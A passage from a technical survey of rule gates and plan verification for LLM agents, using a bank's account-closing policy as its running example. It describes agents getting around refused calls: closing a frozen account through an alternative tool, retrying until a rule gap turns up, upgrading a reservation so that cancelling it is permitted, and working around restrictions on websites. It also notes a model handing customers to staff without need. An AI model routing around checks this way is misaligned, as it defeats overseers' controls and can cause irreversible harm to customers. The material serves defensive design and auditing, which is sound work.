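*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) each present a language for writing the gate's rules. Kamath and colleagues call their system Agent-C. The languages differ in what a rule can refer to and what happens when an agent breaks it.

| System | Parts of a rule | What a rule can test | After a violation |
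|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a trigger, checks and a response | whatever a Python function can compute from the user's request and the steps so far | stop the task, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a set action |
| Agent-C | conditions on calls and their order | earlier calls, their outputs, and read-only queries to the tools' data | discard the call and have the model write another |
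| Agent Behavioral Contracts | starting conditions, invariants, limits on actions, recovery steps | the session's state and each action | record a breach, or try to recover and otherwise hand over to a person |

An AgentSpec rule for holds at the bank would look like this:

```
rule @no_closing_on_hold
trigger close_account
check on_hold
enforce stop
end
```

The check is true when something is wrong, which is the reverse of a precondition. A rule that lists several checks takes effect only when all of them are true, so the four preconditions of `close_account` need four rules, one for each failure. If the bank forgets a rule, that failure doesn't block the call, and a tool without any rules runs unchecked.

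The response `stop` ends the agent's whole task. With `user_inspection`, the agent pauses and asks the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule requires confirmation unless Bob is a verified family member. This works when the user owns the money at risk. But at the bank, the user is Ana, who should not approve an exception to a hold on her own account.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same hazards, so the test did not measure how well the rules would handle unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the robot's rules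 from a few examples, 95.6% of what they stopped was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards, so the model erred mostly by leaving out rules.

Agent-C's rules can refer to the history of the session. Its central form is `Before`, which the bank could use as follows:

```
before(
  close_account(customer=c, account=a), True,
  f: verify_identity(customer=d),
  c == d && output(f) == "verified" && state(on_hold(a)) == false
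)
```

Whenever the agent calls `close_account`, it must already have called `verify_identity` for the same customer, with the result "verified", and there must be no hold on the account at the time of closing. In logical notation, with P for the later tool and P′ for the earlier one, the rule is

∀t: (call(t) = P ∧ φ₁) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (call(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂)

where φ₁ limits the calls to which the rule applies (here it is simply `True`) and φ₂ is the condition on the last line.

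The `state(...)` part is essential because a rule about history alone, such as "the agent must have called `transfer_all` before `close_account`", stays satisfied once the transfer has happened. Such a rule would have let the agent close A7 with $12 in it. A precondition on the current balance avoids this problem. Agent-C can also use `After` to express duties that a precondition can't. For example, the bank could require the agent to send Ana a written confirmation at some point after closing the account. No single call violates this rule, so Agent-C checks it when the agent tries to end the session.

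Agent-C tests a call by adding it to the record of the session and running a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, to check whether the session could still end with every rule satisfied. If it couldn't, Agent-C rejects the call. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the session has complied so far, any call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, which a bank would have to guarantee with transactions.

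Agent-C was tested on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an online store and an airline. In the table, conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and safe success is the share in which it also finished the task correctly. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether a tool call follows the written policy.

| Model and gate | Store: conformance | Store: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
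|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no gate | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, no gate | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no gate | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
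| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

The 100% conformance follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C rejects any call that would break a written rule. The safe success rates are more informative because a strict gate could easily prevent agents from finishing their work. With Agent-C, agents finished slightly more tasks within the rules, and the weaker model improved a great deal. The figures for AgentSpec deserve some caution because the developers of a competing system translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. The gate also slows agents down. Tasks with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without any gate.

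The stronger models from 2025 already followed the store's rules in more than 90% of ordinary tasks. They did much worse when the simulated customer was trying to get something forbidden. In 17 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a gate followed the rules only 23.5% of the time and completed the harmful request 29.4% of the time. In one case, it tried to send a refund to the customer's PayPal account even though its prompt stated that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. With Agent-C, neither Claude nor GPT-5 completed any harmful request. Newer models may resist better, but a bank can expect some customers to make such requests.

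Bhardwaj's contracts cover a whole session. A contract has four parts,

C = (P, I, G, R)

where P contains conditions that must hold when the session starts, I contains invariants that must hold in every state, G limits every action, and R describes how to recover from violations. The word "precondition" is therefore narrower here than in planning, and a condition for closing an account would belong in G. Both I and G distinguish *hard* constraints, which the agent may never break, from *soft* ones, such as a professional tone, which it may break briefly if it recovers within k steps.

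Bhardwaj uses a simple calculation to argue for recovery. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step gets through 100 steps without a violation only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If the recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

This is a good argument for an agent that might become too casual with customers, but not for one that might close a frozen account, because the mistake may be impossible to repair once the money has left. Policy preconditions on irreversible actions therefore have to be hard constraints.

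*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to automatic recovery that loosens a limit after a violation, because an attacker could provoke violations to get looser limits. Bhardwaj defines recovery only for soft constraints, as a sequence of corrective actions, so the objection applies only to some implementations of it. The paper's broader argument, which applies to every gate, is that a person can still approve a wrongly blocked call later, but the harm from a wrongly allowed call may be permanent.

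In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, agents with contracts complied with the hard constraints 88% to 100% of the time. A gate that stopped every violation before it took effect would have reached 100%, so the contracts sometimes detected violations without preventing them, unless these figures count blocked attempts as violations. The abstract also emphasizes that the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but those agents had no mechanism for detecting violations.

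Separating what the agent must do from what it may rely on in a contract can help an auditor. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund contract, which assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and, on that assumption, requires the agent to stay within the authorized limit. If the bank's agent closed a frozen account because the hold register was out of date, the fault under such a contract would lie with the register, not the agent.

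### Where the gate sits

Some developers build the check into the conversation flow instead of attaching it to the tools. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on a benchmark of 97 banking tasks. The rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing any of the bank's data.

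In the phase-based design, a program divides the conversation into phases such as greeting, verification, planning and execution, and offers the model only certain tools in each. Before the execution phase, the program checks whether the customer is verified. In the tool-based design, the model always has all its tools, but the software intercepts any write call that comes before a successful verification and replaces it with a request to verify.

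| Design | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Gate on the conversation phase | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on the write tools | 0% (0 of 467 write calls) | 0.490 | $0.022 |

The phase gate failed because the program has to infer the phase. If it infers the wrong one, a write call can go through unchecked. The phase gate also cut task success by more than half. The tool gate doesn't need to know the phase, and its slightly higher success rate could be due to chance. It more than doubled the cost, partly because verifying first makes some conversations longer.

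The comparison covers only DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received all the documents it needed and broke the rule in only about four of 93 tasks without a gate. The phase gate did better with Claude Haiku 4.5, a less careful model, reducing the share of tasks with an unauthorized write from 41.7% to 11.7%. Lim and colleagues did not report the tool gate's results for Haiku, but it should work equally well there because it blocks early writes whatever the model does.

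Rates like these also depend on the simulated customer. Without a gate, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorized writes in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and in 10.4% with another, so a bank's own rate will probably differ from a published one.

The agent itself makes the call that logs a verification, so the result of 0 out of 467 means only that a successful verification call came before every write. It doesn't guarantee that the customers were who they said they were. That assurance depends on how hard it is for the agent to make the call succeed.

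### After a refusal

Refusing a tool call prevents one action, but the customer still wants the account closed and the agent is still trying to close it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a refusal, using 2,970 runs of tau-bench tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In two of the three designs, a verifier reviewed each proposed call. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the criticism and tried again.

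The verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings the agents completed the task safely less than 5% of the time. After a block, they recovered and finished the task about 21% of the time in the simpler settings and almost never in the harder ones. The extra checking and planning also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but they warn that it comes from a single study and needs replication.

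The study doesn't show that blocking makes agents useless. Safe success was only between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, so blocking could reduce it very little. Overall success, which includes unsafe runs, hardly changed with blocking. The agents' main problem was that they invented identifiers instead of looking up or asking for the real ones, and the verifier often failed to detect this. The lowest recovery figure is also weak evidence, since by one count it comes from three rejections.

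The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions. It was not a symbolic gate, and it had no reliable way to trace where an identifier came from. A program can do this by comparing each identifier in a call with the results of earlier tool calls, and Sah and colleagues recommend such a check.

Agent-C's results are more hopeful. Qwen3-8B is even smaller than the two models in the verifier study, and its safe success on tau-bench's store tasks rose from 11.3% to 42.1% when Agent-C checked its calls. The two studies used different simulated customers and counted violations differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But small models can evidently recover from refusals when the test is exact and they get the chance to write a different call.

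The systems also differ in what they do when the agent keeps proposing forbidden calls. After three rejections in a row, the verifier in the study by Sah and colleagues let the last proposal through so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs. The choice is reasonable for an experiment, but at a bank it would let an agent get a forbidden call through by repeatedly trying. Agent-C stops after a set number of attempts and records an error.

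Agent-C keeps sampling from the model until it gets a call that passes, and the session record contains only the passing calls, so auditors can't see what was rejected. An agent that tried five times to close a frozen account before making a permitted call would appear to have followed the rules throughout. Repeated sampling is also quite likely to find any gap in the rules. The gate should log every rejected attempt, and many rejections in one session are a good reason to alert someone.

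### What a refused agent tries next

An agent whose call is refused may try to make the unmet precondition true, as the STRIPS subgoal loop does and as with `release_hold`. It may instead look for a different action that achieves `closed(A7)`. Suppose the bank also offers `merge_accounts(c, a, b)`, which moves everything from account a to account b and closes a. If its preconditions omit `not on_hold(a)`, the agent can close the frozen account using only calls that pass the gate.

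Developers train language models to finish tasks, and users usually want them to find ways around obstacles. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and that in most of these cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

A bank can check its domain model for both routes. Let T be the set of all actions that the agent can call.

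- If a fact authorizes something when it is present, such as `release_approved(A7)`, no action in T may have it on its add list.
- If a fact authorizes something when it is absent, such as `on_hold(A7)`, no action in T may have it on its delete list, unless that action requires an approval that the agent can't produce.
- If the bank wants to protect an effect, such as `closed(A7)`, every action in T with that effect needs the same policy preconditions.

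A short script can run these tests whenever somebody adds a tool, though an undocumented side effect can still open a route.

The bank's `verify_identity` breaks the rule about add lists, because the agent calls it and it adds `identity_verified(Ana)`, which authorizes other actions. This is acceptable if the agent can only start the check and a separate service compares the passport with the bank's records, but not if the agent passes the verdict to the tool as an argument. In general, the agent may request an authorizing fact, but something it doesn't control has to determine whether the fact becomes true.

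That also helps determine how much a refusal should reveal. If A7 isn't empty yet, the gate should name the missing fact, because the agent is allowed to empty the account. If the obstacle is a hold, the refusal should state that a person has to decide and that the agent should stop working on this request. (Soteria, which checks whole plans, gives the agent guidance on how to recover.) If no action in T can remove the hold, telling the agent about it does little harm, though the agent could still try to persuade an employee to release it.

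Auditors can look for the same pattern in the log. A refused `close_account(Ana, A7)` followed by a successful `merge_accounts(Ana, A7, A9)` is suspicious even though the gate allowed the second call. A program can find such pairs by searching for refused calls whose intended effect occurred later in the same session. Each pair is either a legitimate second attempt, such as when the agent empties the account before trying again, or evidence of a missing precondition.

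### Tools that can do anything

All of this assumes that each tool has a short list of effects, but the add and delete lists for a command shell or a Python interpreter would have to include every fact that its user account can change. If the agent has a shell with write access to the bank's database, it can mark A7 as closed without calling `close_account`, so the preconditions on that tool are never checked.

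Wang and colleagues tried to cover a Python interpreter with AgentSpec, which checks each program before it runs. Under one rule, AgentSpec prompts the user to inspect any program that both contacts a website outside an approved list and outputs something. To detect file deletion, they suggest searching the program for a command such as `os.system("rm")`. But Python has several other ways to delete a file, and no checker can determine what every possible program will do.

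In their tests, an agent wrote 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, where inspection showed that the agent's code didn't contain the fault. Excluding those, the rules caught about 91%. The researchers then acted as the user and judged roughly one in six of the flagged programs harmless. These are respectable results for simple text searches, but the agent was just following instructions. An agent trying to get around an earlier refusal would be a much harder test.

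Even a precise rule covers only the kinds of events its author thought to include. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe an agent that may answer an email from a certain sender only if the address accepts replies. The agent reads the email, leaks a password, and then sends a permitted answer. It has obeyed the rule, because the rule's vocabulary covers only reading and sending emails. They propose forbidding everything by default and granting the agent only specific capabilities, in this case reading and answering emails. The gate at the start of this section likewise refuses any tool that has no description.

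The simplest solution for closing accounts is not to give the agent a shell. If an agent needs one, for instance to analyze data, the bank can run the shell under a user account that has no permission to write to the accounts database. The database will then reject any attempt to close A7 from the shell, however the agent phrases the command. Lim and colleagues had to move the check from the conversation to the tool, and with general-purpose tools it has to move again, from the tool to the data. An agent with read access can still copy customer records, so the bank would also have to limit which network addresses the shell can reach.

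## Checking a whole plan before it runs

A gate that tests one call at a time can let an agent start a task it can't finish. Suppose the bank's agent cancels the standing payments from A7, which the rules allow, then verifies Ana's identity, and only then finds that a hold prevents it from closing the account. The gate judged every call correctly, but Ana's account is still open and her rent payment has been cancelled. If the agent has to write down its whole plan first, a program can find the problem before the first call.

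### Simulating the plan

VAL, the validator behind several of the experiments described earlier, does this for plans in PDDL. Its developers built it for the third International Planning Competition in 2002, where the entrants' planners produced more than 5,000 plans, as Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with continuous effects*, recall. For a plain sequence of actions, it works like this:

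1. Start with the initial state.
2. Test the next action's precondition in the current state. If it fails, the plan is not executable.
3. Otherwise, remove the facts that the action deletes, put in those it adds, and return to step 2.
4. After the last action, test the goal. The plan is valid if every action could run and the goal holds.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan failed, and a more detailed mode lists the actions at fault. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) added advice on what would have to change. VAL lists the missing facts when an action needs several at once, and the alternatives when any one of several would do. For the plan that closes A7 before emptying it, VAL would advise making `balance_zero(A7)` true.

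Howey and colleagues wanted VAL to help people who write plans by hand. They were working on operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, where a plan must never let the battery charge fall below a minimum. People had to write the first plan because some goals were too political or ambiguous for a planning language, and operators resisted handing the job to a machine. VAL checked the plan, people corrected it, and VAL checked it again. VAL can also produce a step-by-step report of the validation, which an auditor could file with the plan.

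VAL can also make simple repairs itself, for instance when only one action could supply a missing fact. For oversight, these repairs, like SCLPlan's, should leave alone any fact that only a person may change.

### Validators with a proof

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) points out that a validator adds trust mainly because it can be much simpler than the planner it checks, and so easier for people to inspect. The validator VAL has lost some of this advantage because it is written in C++ with many optimizations for speed, and it has contained bugs.

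Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found cases in which VAL accepted invalid plans. In their example, an action needs the fact `P(OA, OB)`, the state contains only `P(O, AOB)`, and VAL treats the two as the same. Run together, the names in both facts spell OAOB. A bank with this bug could let Ana close A7 because a customer called An owns an account called AA7. VAL also rejected some valid plans and crashed on 111 benchmark problems. The wrong acceptances had never shown up on the competition's benchmarks, which is a warning against trusting a checker because it has worked so far. (Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to VAL's maintainers.)

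For their own validator, they first defined what a valid plan is in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL. They then wrote a checker and proved that it accepts a problem and a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by that definition. The checker runs about as fast as VAL. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the files and displays the result, so people still have to trust that code. Abdulaziz and Koller later did the same for plans whose actions take time and can overlap.

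Using a validator that has been proved correct removes one source of error, but probably not the largest one at a bank, because the proof covers whether the validator interprets PDDL correctly, not whether the PDDL rules match the bank's policy.

### Rules about the course of a plan

Some policies concern the states that a plan passes through and not only what each action needs. PDDL 3.0 can express these as *trajectory constraints*. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, distinguish strong constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from soft ones, which only affect how good a plan is. Three kinds of constraint would be useful at the bank:

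| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `always p` | p holds in every state | A7 is never both closed and on hold |
| `sometime-before p q` | if p ever holds, q held earlier | the bank verified Ana before A7 was closed |
| `sometime-after p q` | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | Ana gets a confirmation once A7 is closed |

The first example catches a frozen account being closed through either `merge_accounts` or `close_account`, because it applies to the result, whichever tool produces it. It misses a plan that calls `release_hold` and then closes A7, because A7 is never closed and on hold at the same time. For a task in which A7 starts out frozen, the constraint has to be `always on_hold(A7)`, which resembles Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb`. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* extends the idea to constraints on actions, which suits policies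 that require a particular step.

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used VAL to test plans written by a language model for robot tasks against trajectory constraints, such as "nothing may ever be on top of a fragile block". On a real robot arm, a plan that stacked blocks in a forbidden order caused a collision.

They also used VAL's results as a training signal. Plans that broke a safety constraint always scored lowest, followed by plans with an unmet precondition, then plans that only missed the goal. Within the first two groups, a plan scored higher the later its first violation came. After imitation training and this second stage, Qwen3-14B solved 88% to 100% of new problems in four domains, compared with 0% to 2% before training. Its plans still broke a safety constraint in 2% of the problems in one domain. The ranking suits oversight better than most training rewards do because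 it puts keeping the rules above finishing the task, but with a 2% violation rate, every plan still needs to be checked.

### Working backward from the goal

VAL works forward from a known state. It is also possible to start at the goal and work out what the plan needs. Let G be the set of facts that must hold after action a, and suppose that a deletes none of them. Then the facts that must hold before a are

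(G \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

Working backward from a set of required facts G through an action a removes the facts that a supplies and adds the facts that a needs. If a deletes a fact in G, it can't come directly before G. If G requires a fact to be absent, that requirement is removed when a deletes the fact, and a can't come directly before G if it adds the fact.

In Ana's plan, the goal is `closed(A7)`. Before `close_account(Ana, A7)`, the plan needs that action's four conditions: a verified identity, ownership of A7, a zero balance and no hold. One step earlier, `transfer_all` supplies the zero balance, so that condition drops out. In its place come the transfer's own conditions, including ownership of A9 and money in A7. Before `verify_identity`, the list has five entries:

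- `document_received(Ana)`
- `owns(Ana, A7)`
- `owns(Ana, A9)`
- not `balance_zero(A7)`
- not `on_hold(A7)`

An employee who confirms these five facts knows that the entire plan will work, provided the action descriptions are right and nobody else changes the facts in the meantime. The list includes the hold, which no action tests for until the second step, so checking the list before the first step would have saved Ana's rent payment.

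Planners use this computation too. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) uses it to turn a problem with trajectory constraints into an ordinary planning problem, which a planner without support for such constraints can then solve.

### Triangle tables

The backward computation is as old as STRIPS. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, called each of these lists of requirements a *kernel*. The program PLANEX used the kernels to supervise the robot Shakey while it carried out a plan. To avoid testing the same fact twice, it kept all the kernels of a plan in a single triangular table, which Fikes and colleagues called a *triangle table* a year later. For Ana's plan, it looks like this:

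| Needed by | True from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: `verify_identity` | `document_received(Ana)` | | | |
| Step 2: `transfer_all` | `owns(Ana, A7)`, `owns(Ana, A9)`, not `balance_zero(A7)`, not `on_hold(A7)` | `identity_verified(Ana)` | | |
| Step 3: `close_account` | `owns(Ana, A7)`, not `on_hold(A7)` | `identity_verified(Ana)` | `balance_zero(A7)` | |
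| The goal | | | | `closed(A7)` |

The kernel for a step consists of the entries in its row and all the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the one for that step's own additions. For step 3, these are ownership of A7, no hold, a verified identity and a zero balance. If every condition in a kernel is true, the rest of the plan can run from that step.

Before every action, PLANEX looked for the last kernel that held, starting with the goal and moving backward. If the goal held, it stopped. If the kernel for some step held, it ran that step and searched again. If none did, it called STRIPS for a new plan. At the bank, the search would go as follows:

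| Situation | Last kernel that holds | PLANEX's response |
|---|---|---|
| An employee verified Ana this morning | step 2 | skip step 1 and transfer the money |
| A shop's $12 refund arrives after the transfer | step 2 | transfer again |
| A7 is empty and nothing else has changed | step 3 | close the account |
| The compliance department places a hold after the transfer | none | make a new plan |

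One rule thus lets the program skip a step, repeat it or give up on the plan. In an example from Fikes, the robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of its surroundings is wrong in several places. The robot bumps into a box it didn't know about and tries the same step again. It then finds that two of the boxes are already together and skips that push. When a door turns out to be closed, it plans a new route through two other doors.

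This scheme needs changing for oversight. When no kernel held, PLANEX gave STRIPS each kernel as a goal, to look for a short detour back to the old plan. In the last row of the table, the shortest detour is `release_hold`, so the program should hand that case to a person.

PLANEX also skips any step that neither a later step nor the goal depends on. Fikes and colleagues welcomed this because STRIPS sometimes included useless detours. But suppose the bank's policy requires the agent to warn Ana about fees before closing the account. PLANEX will skip the warning unless it adds a fact that appears in a later precondition or in the goal, and the same is true of any other required step.

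### Plans that branch

Ana's plan is a fixed list of steps, but the steps of an agent that talks to customers can rarely all be set in advance, because the next step depends on what a tool returns. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes plans with branches, and a program then verifies each plan for every result the tools could return.

Soteria starts from two kinds of rule. A *tool contract* consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on what it returns. A *policy specification* concerns the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule, for example, allows the agent to cancel a reservation only if none of its flights has been flown:

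∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation must follow a check confirming that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. Other rules restrict where data can come from. A refund amount, for instance, must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make one up.

A language model drafts the rules from the policy, and people then go through the policy clause by clause, looking for wrong or missing rules. This process produced 24 rules for an airline, 33 for an online store and 41 for a set of office and file tasks.

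The plan itself is a *guarded transition system*. It consists of states, connected by transitions that each make at most one call. A *guard* is a condition that decides which transition the plan takes. In a slightly simplified version of Soteria's language, the start of a plan for the bank could look like this:

```
state START:
    result = call(verify_identity, customer)
    goto DECIDE

state DECIDE:
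    if result == "verified":   goto EMPTY_ACCOUNT
    elif result == "rejected": goto REFUSE
```

For each state s, Soteria works out a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true when the plan gets there. It builds the formula from the postconditions of the calls so far and the guards that led to the state. It then hands three questions to Dafny, a tool that tries to prove statements about programs:

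- **Is every call allowed?** If the plan calls tool a with arguments v in state s under guard g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition P(v).
- **Can the plan get stuck?** In a state with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that at least one branch is always open. Every state must also be reachable.
- **Does every path obey the policy?** The verifier keeps a list of the calls along each path, with their order, inputs and results, and tests every rule wherever the plan can end.

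Suppose the contract of `verify_identity` lists a third possible result, "manual review". The plan above has no branch for it, so Dafny would reject the plan before the agent had contacted anyone. A gate would detect the gap only when a customer's check returned that result. VAL follows one sequence of actions, so it would detect the gap only if someone tested that case.

Checking every path also covers actions that an agent must take later. In the file tasks, an agent that writes a file must then read it back. Agent-C checks for such actions when the agent tries to end the session, whereas Soteria rejects a plan before it runs if the plan can finish without them.

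When verification fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If no attempt passes every test, Soteria uses the plan that passed the most tests and adds warnings about the ones it failed.

To keep plans short, Soteria uses a library of *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. It verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it as a single tool with its own contract. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

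The library of sub-plans may also be the best place for human review. People tend to examine plans more closely than single actions, but no employee could read every plan Soteria writes, because it produces a new one each time the customer says something, usually within a few seconds. A compliance officer could instead read the few dozen sub-plans once, and again whenever the policy changes.

### When the agent leaves the plan

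A proof about a plan holds only if the agent follows the plan. In Soteria's normal mode, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps but can call any tool it likes. A separate monitor therefore checks each proposed call, first against the tool's precondition and then against every relevant rule, as if the call were already in the record. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if they disagree, since the proof relied on that postcondition. At the end, it checks whether any duty is outstanding.

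The plan becomes useful again after a call is refused. In the study by Sah and colleagues, agents often failed to recover from a blocked call. An agent under Soteria still has the flowchart, which shows the remaining steps and what each branch depends on. If the flowchart offers no alternative, the agent falls back on its own reasoning.

A stricter mode runs only fully verified plans and permits only the calls that the plan allows at that point. He and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work, but in their example it also blocks a harmless request. If a customer wants to cancel one reservation and also asks about another, the strict mode blocks the second lookup because it isn't in the plan. For closing accounts, that seems acceptable. The bank could also allow read-only calls and require only writes to follow the plan.

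Even the strict mode depends on accurate contracts. Bellibatlu and colleagues found tools in research benchmarks that did not do what their documentation described, and a proof based on such a description could not be relied on. Soteria's check of results catches some of these mismatches, but only after the tool has run.

Soteria's rules, like Agent-C's rules about history, concern the record of calls rather than the state of the world. They stay satisfied even if a hold arrives after the check, so the bank would still need a gate that reads the hold register at the moment of closing.

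### What the tests of Soteria found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. They compared it with four alternatives: no gate, NeMo Guardrails (in which a language model judges every call), AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Success means finishing the task without breaking a rule. The table compares Soteria with the best alternative in each row, and gives the cost per task with no gate and with Soteria.

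| Tasks | Model | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Cost, no gate | Cost, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Store (114) | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
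| | Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (43) | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.34 | $0.08 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria reached 100% conformance in every row, while no alternative got above 93%. It was more expensive in the two customer service settings because it replanned after each message. On Toolathlon, a set of long office and file tasks, it planned only once per task and was cheaper than having no gate.

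The transcripts help explain Opus's striking gain in the store. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed for an exchange, then passed the customer to a human employee instead of making the exchange. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with all of them when a plan named the next step. The handovers were unnecessary, so the improvement is real. But a plan can make an agent less likely to involve a person, so an overseer should write the handovers that matter into the plan.

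Results on Toolathlon were weaker. Success stayed between 9.3% and 18.6%, and Opus finished fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. With no gate, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks but broke a rule in more than half of those. Many of the rules in this set concern good habits, such as reading a file back after writing it, so some of the disqualified runs may have done no harm.

One result also looks weaker when repeated. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. To save money, the researchers allowed only three planning attempts in these runs instead of eight. Soteria's conformance was still 100%, compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

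### Which part prevents violations

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

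Verifying the plan barely reduced the number of violations. Since nearly all plans with sub-plans passed verification, most of the remaining violations probably happened when the agent departed from its plan. The monitor, which checks at the tool, removed all violations and also raised success the most. Based on these figures, it is clearly the better choice for a bank that can adopt only one of the two.

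These results don't show that plan verification is useless. The researchers never tested the monitor with an unverified plan or without a plan, so nobody knows how much of the final 60% and 62% depends on the verified plan. AgentSpec, the closest comparison to a monitor without a plan, did worse with translated versions of the same rules, but it differs from Soteria's monitor in other ways.

The perfect conformance score counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so anything below 100% would have been a bug. He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. People had already compared the rules with the policy clause by clause, but some errors were only found after agents had acted. The 100% score therefore applies to the corrected rules, and a bank would have to run its agent on the uncorrected ones first.

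One of the airline transcripts shows how a rule can miss a workaround. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the policy allows cancellation in business class. GPT-5.4-mini, without a gate, upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The run got full marks on the benchmark, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. As in the STRIPS subgoal loop, the agent found an unmet precondition and made it true.

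Soteria's monitor would have blocked that run, because the agent never checked whether any flight had been flown. But the rule about who may cancel would not have prevented the trick by itself. It requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class, so the agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again and cancel. The test of add lists in the previous section would flag this, because the upgrade tool adds a fact that authorizes cancellation.

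### Steps that involve no tool call

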